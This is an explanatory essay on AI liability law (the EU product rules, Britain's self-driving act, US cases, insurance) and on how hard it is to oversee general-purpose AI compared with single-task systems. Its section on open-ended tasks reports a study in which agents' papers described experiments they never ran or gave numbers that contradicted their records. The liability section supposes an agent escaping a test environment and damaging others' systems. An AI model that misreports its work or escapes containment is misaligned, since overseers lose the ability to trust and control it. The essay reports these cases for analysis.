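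An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, even if it was careful itself. That helps the woman, since the chain has more money than the pharmacist. But software is not an employee, so a wrong green light does not by itself make the chain liable under this rule. A company that replaces staff with software is therefore liable for less negligence, unless courts treat the software's mistakes as the company's own, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot.

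Contracts mostly affect how the companies divide the loss between themselves. Suppose the chain's contract with the software's maker caps the maker's liability to the chain at one year's licence fee, €6,000. If the chain compensates the woman and then claims under that contract, it gets back at most €6,000 and bears the other €34,000. The woman never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind her. A notice at the counter saying that AI can make mistakes would do little to protect the chain. In Britain, for example, a business cannot use a notice to escape liability for an injury that its negligence causes.

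### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability is about to become much more useful to people in the woman's position. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

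Liability under the directive depends on whether the product was as safe as the law requires or as people are entitled to expect, not on whether its maker was careless. This test is awkward for AI because a maker whose software catches 99% of dangerous combinations can argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection and that the woman was unlucky. She has a good reply, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, but the directive does not say how much weight to give that failure.

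Proving a defect in AI software would once have required an expert witness and a lot of luck. Under the directive, the case could go like this:

1. The woman presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her prescriptions and hospital records.
2. At her request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. The judge can restrict who sees trade secrets and can tell the maker to present the material in an understandable form.
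3. If the maker does not hand the evidence over, the court presumes that the software was defective. It does the same if the software broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
4. If the evidence is too technical for her to prove her case, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury.

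The maker can try to rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model made a particular mistake. But even if a developer could not have foreseen one wrong answer, ordinary testing should reveal that the software misses some combinations.

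A maker is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect came from an update under the maker's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

### What the directive would change in earlier cases

Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million in compensation. On the same findings, the directive would have let the victims claim the full $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to seek the other $86.43 million from the driver or his insurer. The directive provides only for compensation, so the jury's $200 million in punitive damages would have had no basis in it.

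An injured driver would have a weaker claim than a bystander, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault. But the maker could not enforce a clause waiving the driver's right to sue, because the directive bars companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract.

A company can also become a manufacturer without selling software. The pharmacy chain would count as one if it developed the checking software for its own use or put its own name on someone else's product. It would also count if it substantially modified the software without the maker's consent and then put it into service.

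### National laws and the deadline

A directive generally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law, and many countries are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

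The national laws will also differ, even though the directive is meant to make them nearly uniform. Finland will not let makers defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, whereas Germany will in most cases. Finland and Sweden also propose to make it easier for claimants to show that a case is too technical to prove. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that disclosure rules differ too. Denmark's bill lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already holds, but Finland's lets them order only changes to how existing evidence is presented.

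### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a shop that loses its customer database does not.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses either. A person who loses a job offer because of hiring software, a contractor who loses customers because of a false AI answer, or a customer whose AI agent makes a bad payment has to rely on some other law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its agent with the client.

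A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. The European Commission introduced it in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

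In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and such claims now depend on each country's own law.

The argument over AI liability has since reopened. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse as innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that parts of it are not yet in force.

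Kokalari's reply misses part of the problem, since the AI Act mainly regulates how companies behave and does little to compensate anyone. Van Sparrentak also wants the new act to cover testing and development, where current law does have a gap. A manufacturer has a defence under the Product Liability Directive if it never put the product on the market or into service. The directive might therefore not cover the damage if an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and harms somebody else's systems. It also would not cover damage to data that the victim used for business.

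### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has a special rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the authorised company is primarily responsible instead. The person still has duties other than driving, such as insuring the car.

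Some authorised cars may ask the person to take over. Someone who ignores the request becomes responsible again once the time allowed has run out, so their protection from liability depends on the car giving enough warning. People using driver assistance have no such protection, so a British driver who reached for a phone with Autosteer on would still be legally in charge of the car.

Compensation for crashes falls mainly under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to find a fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

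The government is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said that small taxi and bus services without safety drivers could start in spring 2026, and that the full Act would take effect from the second half of 2027. The part on permits for passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Limits on marketing vehicles as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

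### Leaving it to the courts

The United States has no national equivalent of the European directive or the British Act. Courts mostly apply general state law to each new kind of harm, and lawyers have to fit AI into categories that legislators created for other purposes. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* had to argue that employers had delegated hiring to a software company, and people harmed by a feed have to overcome the platform's immunity from liability for other people's posts.

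Whether software is a product remains unsettled in many states. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge allowed claims over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas its chatbots expressed.

This approach lets a jury look closely at what a driver saw and what a company knew, as the one in *Benavides* did, and American courts already let claimants demand a great deal of evidence from companies. But it is slow. The Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still pending. When Tesla settles instead, the families get compensation, but other drivers and carmakers have no ruling to go by.

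### Insurance for AI errors

Companies normally insure themselves against claims like these, but some insurers have become wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

Insurers worry more about many claims arriving together than about the size of any one claim. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance this year of a €40,000 claim. If their mistakes are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same software and it has a hidden fault, there may be a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average cost is €400,000 either way, but in the second case the insurer might have to pay €40 million at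 once.

In 2025, by contrast, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by a company called Armilla, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. Such cover gives the insurer a reason to test the software, and customers can roughly judge the software's risk from the price. Reed Smith advises companies to check their existing policies for exclusions before the new European rules apply.

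### The moral crumple zone

The party that pays for a harm may not be the one that gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors although their instruments had misled them.

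In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars.

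The idea fits the cases in this field unevenly:

| Case | Nearest person | Could that person have prevented the harm? | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe | Safety driver | Yes, by staying alert through long, uneventful drives | The driver in criminal law |
| Tesla crash in Key Largo | Driver | Yes, with 11 seconds' clear view of the junction | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| School bus in Austin | Remote assistant | Yes, by answering the question correctly | Mostly Waymo |
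| Invented court cases in *Mata* | Lawyer | Yes, by looking them up | The lawyers and their firm |
| Robodebt | People on benefits | No | First the people on benefits, later the government |

It was fair to blame the lawyers in *Mata*, because they had plenty of time and the means to check. The Austin case is evidence against the theory, because federal investigators and the school district focused on the company, not the employee who gave the wrong answer. Robodebt was worse than a crumple zone in one respect, because the people who had to answer for the system's mistakes were its victims.

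Vasquez and the Key Largo driver are harder to judge. Both could have looked up, and both had agreed to watch the road. But decades of research on vigilance had shown that many people in their position would eventually stop watching. It seems fair to hold a person responsible for looking away and the company responsible for relying on someone who predictably would. The Key Largo jury did roughly that, while Arizona prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

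Under civil law, employers usually pay for their staff's mistakes, but an employee can still get a criminal record or lose their career. The British Act removes criminal liability for driving offences from the person in the car, though someone supervising a test car or a driver-assistance system can still be prosecuted.

### Should the company using the AI always pay?

One proposal would make deployers, the companies that use AI to make decisions, strictly liable. They would have to pay for the harm those decisions cause even if they had been careful. In the pharmacy example, the woman could claim €40,000 from the chain without showing that the pharmacist was careless or the software was defective.

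The main argument for holding the deployer strictly liable is that it makes most of the choices that affect safety. The pharmacy chain decides how many prescriptions go through the software and how long pharmacists spend on each, and it keeps the money it saves. A court in a negligence case sees only some of these choices. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives people too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do, because they pay nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Strict liability would also stop the chain from using the pharmacist's signature as proof of its own care.

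The cost may be easy to spread. If the software injures 12 people in every million prescriptions, compensating them all would cost

12 × €40,000 = €480,000

or 48 cents per prescription. Without strict liability, a few unlucky patients might bear that cost themselves.

The same figures show the main danger. Suppose that pharmacists without the software would injure 20 people per million prescriptions, and that courts would find negligence in half of those cases. The chain would then pay

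10 × €40,000 = €400,000

The company would save €80,000 by going back to a method that injures eight more people. Strict liability for AI alone can discourage a company from using the safer option. This matters most where AI already does well, as Waymo's injury record suggests it does in driving. Applying the same strict rule to human and machine mistakes would remove this disincentive but would be a much bigger change to the law.

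Some deployers also have little control over the software. A family doctor with one eye-screening camera cannot test its software on thousands of patients or repair it, so the maker's promise to accept liability makes sense there. And strict liability needs a clear harm. The woman at the pharmacy was clearly injured, but a rejected job applicant may have lost to someone better, so a court would first have to decide what the right decision was.

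The case for strict liability is strongest for physical injuries caused by large operators, such as robotaxi companies, which control how their cars run and can insure a whole fleet. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first already gives people hit by a self-driving car much of that protection. For lending and hiring decisions, requiring companies to disclose aggregate results would probably help more than strict liability, because most people who are harmed never learn that they have a claim.

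## How single-task systems differ from general-purpose AI

Aggregate results are useful only if the cases they cover are similar. A lender can report what happened to 50,000 loan applications, and the next application will probably resemble many of them, but requests to a chatbot vary far more.

### Five properties that make oversight easier

Similar cases are one of five properties that overseers rely on:

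- **A bounded operating domain.** Testers know which conditions to cover, and a regulator can remove one that causes trouble, as California did with freeways.
- **A measurable outcome.** People can agree on what counts as a mistake and count them.
- **Enough similar cases.** Analysts can tell a bad system from bad luck.
- **A safe fallback.** The system has something fairly harmless to do when it fails or is unsure.
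- **A stable version.** The system in use is the one that somebody tested.

The seven cases have these properties to very different degrees.

| Case | Bounded domain | Measurable outcome | Enough similar cases | Safe fallback | Stable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Yes | Yes, crashes | For injuries, not yet for deaths | Usually, a safe stop | Between updates |
| Driver assistance | Partly, since drivers can ignore the limits | Partly, since crashes also depend on the driver | Yes, but carmakers hold the data | Weak, a driver with seconds to react | Between updates |
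| News feeds | Yes | No agreed measure | Yes | Yes, a chronological feed | No |
| Chatbots and AI search | No | For some questions | Only within one kind of question | Declining to answer | No |
| Medical imaging | Yes | Yes, later diagnoses | Yes | Yes, a human reader | Mostly |
| Claims and applications | Yes | Partly, since wrong refusals stay hidden | Yes | Usually, referral to a person | Varies |
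| Coding agents | Only if a sandbox sets one | Partly, through tests | Few | Undo, if the action is reversible | No |

Medical imaging systems perform best, and the two general-purpose cases, chatbots and coding agents, perform worst. Imaging's lead may help explain why American regulators let eye-screening software work without a doctor.

A single-task system can still be hard to oversee. The recommender system behind a feed does one job in one app, but it has no error rate because there is no agreed measure of success.

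### Humanity's First Exam

General-purpose models can also be inconsistent within a single kind of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without web search or other tools.

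On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The Google researchers then used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole group right, with four tries at each of the four variants. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

Getting 16 answers right in a row is a demanding test. If a model had a 97% chance on each try and its errors were independent, its chance of a perfect group would be

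0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The leading models did much better than 61% because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

Anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised has to deal with both occasional and consistent errors. Software can catch occasional errors by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers, but this won't help if the model is wrong every time. Checking the answer with another company's model may not help either, because both models may make the same error. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three.

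Relying on models to signal when they need human help also looks unreliable. When models answered questions incorrectly, an AI judge found that Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The study did not measure how often models hedged when they were right, so an expression of doubt may be a weak sign of error.

A model that reads 2,000 delivery labels a day with 97% accuracy makes 60 mistakes a day, and most may look just like correct readings. That might be acceptable if a misread label only delays a parcel, but not if the parcels contain medicines.

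The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Still, the results show that a model's accuracy on a single try, the figure usually reported, is a poor guide to whether it will get the same simple job right every time. They don't show that people are more consistent than AI, because people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested whether people could get all 16 answers right.

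### Why one error rate says little about another

Scores also varied widely between kinds of task. This table gives the share of groups that two of the models would get completely right:

| Model | Arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks | Counting and reading things in images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |

A warehouse manager whose tasks resemble the ones in the exam might test Gemini 4 Hydrogen on stock calculations and find that it fails 6.7% of the groups. If the manager, satisfied with that result, also used it to count boxes in photographs, it would fail 52.1%, nearly eight times the rate.

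An overall score would not have warned the manager, because it depends on the mix of work. If 90% of the tasks are calculations and 10% are photographs, the scores are

Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 0.9 × 93.3 + 0.1 × 47.9 ≈ 88.8%

Claude Fable 5.2: 0.9 × 83.3 + 0.1 × 62.4 ≈ 81.2%

When the mix is 10% calculations and 90% photographs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen falls to 52.4%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 64.5%. The samples are small enough that the differences between the two models could be due to chance, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen's drop from calculations to photographs is too large for chance to explain.

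The same unevenness appears in real work, as OpenAI found with its research agents.

Human intuition is a poor guide to where a model will fail. In the exam, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on images, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. A supervisor who checks only the work that people find difficult could easily miss the work that the model is most likely to get wrong.

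Even a test on the right task can go out of date. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final evaluation, Google retired one of the models they had used to develop the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and redirected requests for it to a newer model. Changing a model's settings can also change its results. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for perfect groups fell from 92% to 74% when the researchers set it to reason less. If a business tests a model at the higher setting and then switches to the lower one to save money, it has in effect not tested the system it is using.

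### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Some researchers think the more important divide is between tasks with answers that someone can check quickly, such as counting mugs or writing code that must pass a test, and open-ended ones, such as deciding which experiment to run. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on the two kinds of task.

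Their main evidence is an experiment they helped run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on AI models for each project. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent.

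Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But other tests support the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the follow-ups met all the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents trying to invent a new training method achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a human-devised method.

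In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that AI is improving quickly even on tasks whose answers are hard to check, though it is perhaps two years behind on them. On one set of realistic legal tasks, OpenAI's best model completed none in March 2026 and about 16% by November. On another test, which compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with experts' ratings, the trend reaches human level in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that a few skills, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly.

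Both sides could be right, since AI can improve quickly at open-ended work and still be far behind. Todd has the better case on the direction of progress, and AI companies have released stronger models since the Kirgis experiment. For oversight, though, the difficulty of checking an AI's work matters as much as the AI's skill. A person can run a failed program and watch it crash, but may need days to discover that the agent behind a plausible research paper never did the experiment.

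### What general models do better

Good test results for single-task systems may not hold up in ordinary use, which is a serious weakness. Limiting a system to one narrow domain does little to prevent this if the tests do not represent conditions in that domain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of software from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospitals, the software missed two-thirds of cases.

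General models can sometimes handle situations that nobody planned for. A program trained only to recognise traffic lights cannot interpret a police officer waving cars past a collision, but a model trained on a vast range of text and images might.

General-purpose models can also explain their answers, which is useful when the explanation exposes a mistake. In the exam, some models, usually the smaller ones, failed simple text procedures. In 42 of these 132 failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. A person reading the working would have caught the error, but software that copies only the last line would have missed it.

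General models can also help check other systems. The AI check in Claude Code blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agent's own review process never recommended accepting a paper. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Such criticism is probably most useful when a person, or a rule the agent cannot override, determines what happens next.

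### General models inside cars and feeds

Companies are now putting general-purpose models inside single-task products. Waymo's cars use a model trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to interpret rare scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead.

This model only supplies hints to the faster driving software, because it is too slow for real-time control and its spatial reasoning is too weak, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate safety system then checks each path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

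Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, explained this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot go back and try again after an error. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because some rivals rely on a single AI system to do all the driving. Its own safeguards also have limits, since they did not stop its cars from entering a freeway construction zone in November.

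General models can also help test single-task systems. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator can test the driving software in situations that would be nearly impossible to arrange on a real road, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. These tests depend on the simulation's accuracy, so a car that avoids a simulated elephant might still misjudge a real one.

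A Waymo car still has most of the five properties even with a general model inside it. It has an approved domain, it can make a safe stop, and anyone can count its crashes. This suggests that overseers should look at the job a company gives a model before looking at the type of model.

X's feed supports the same conclusion. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X published new code for ranking the feed in January 2026, using a design adapted from the language model Grok-1. The software doesn't write text, but predicts how a user will respond to each post. X's documentation (2026) lists 15 possible responses, from liking the post to blocking its author. X has replaced all its hand-designed inputs, and most of its rules of thumb, with what the model learns from users' behaviour. A more powerful model may predict the responses better, but people still have to decide how much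 each one counts in the ranking.

### Regulating a use or a model

When one model can do many jobs, legislators have to choose whether to regulate the model or its uses. Most of the rules in the seven cases regulate uses. For example, Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal of care, whether the insurer's software is a simple formula or a chatbot.

Such rules work less well when nobody has declared what a system is for. The FDA generally decides whether software is a medical device based on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot's maker can say it does not intend the product to diagnose disease, even if thousands of people ask the chatbot about their blood tests.

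The EU's AI Act regulates both single-task systems and general-purpose AI. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Since August 2025, the Act has also placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, however customers use the models. These companies must document how they trained and tested a model, and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation.

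Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to things like public health or safety. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

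None of these duties requires a maker to publish an error rate for interpreting leases or blood tests. Makers cannot reasonably be expected to publish one for every possible use, so the testing falls largely to whoever chooses the use. The Act partly reflects this, because an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as a company that built one. The employer would then have to vouch for a model it did not train, and the Act does not oblige the maker to keep the tested version available.
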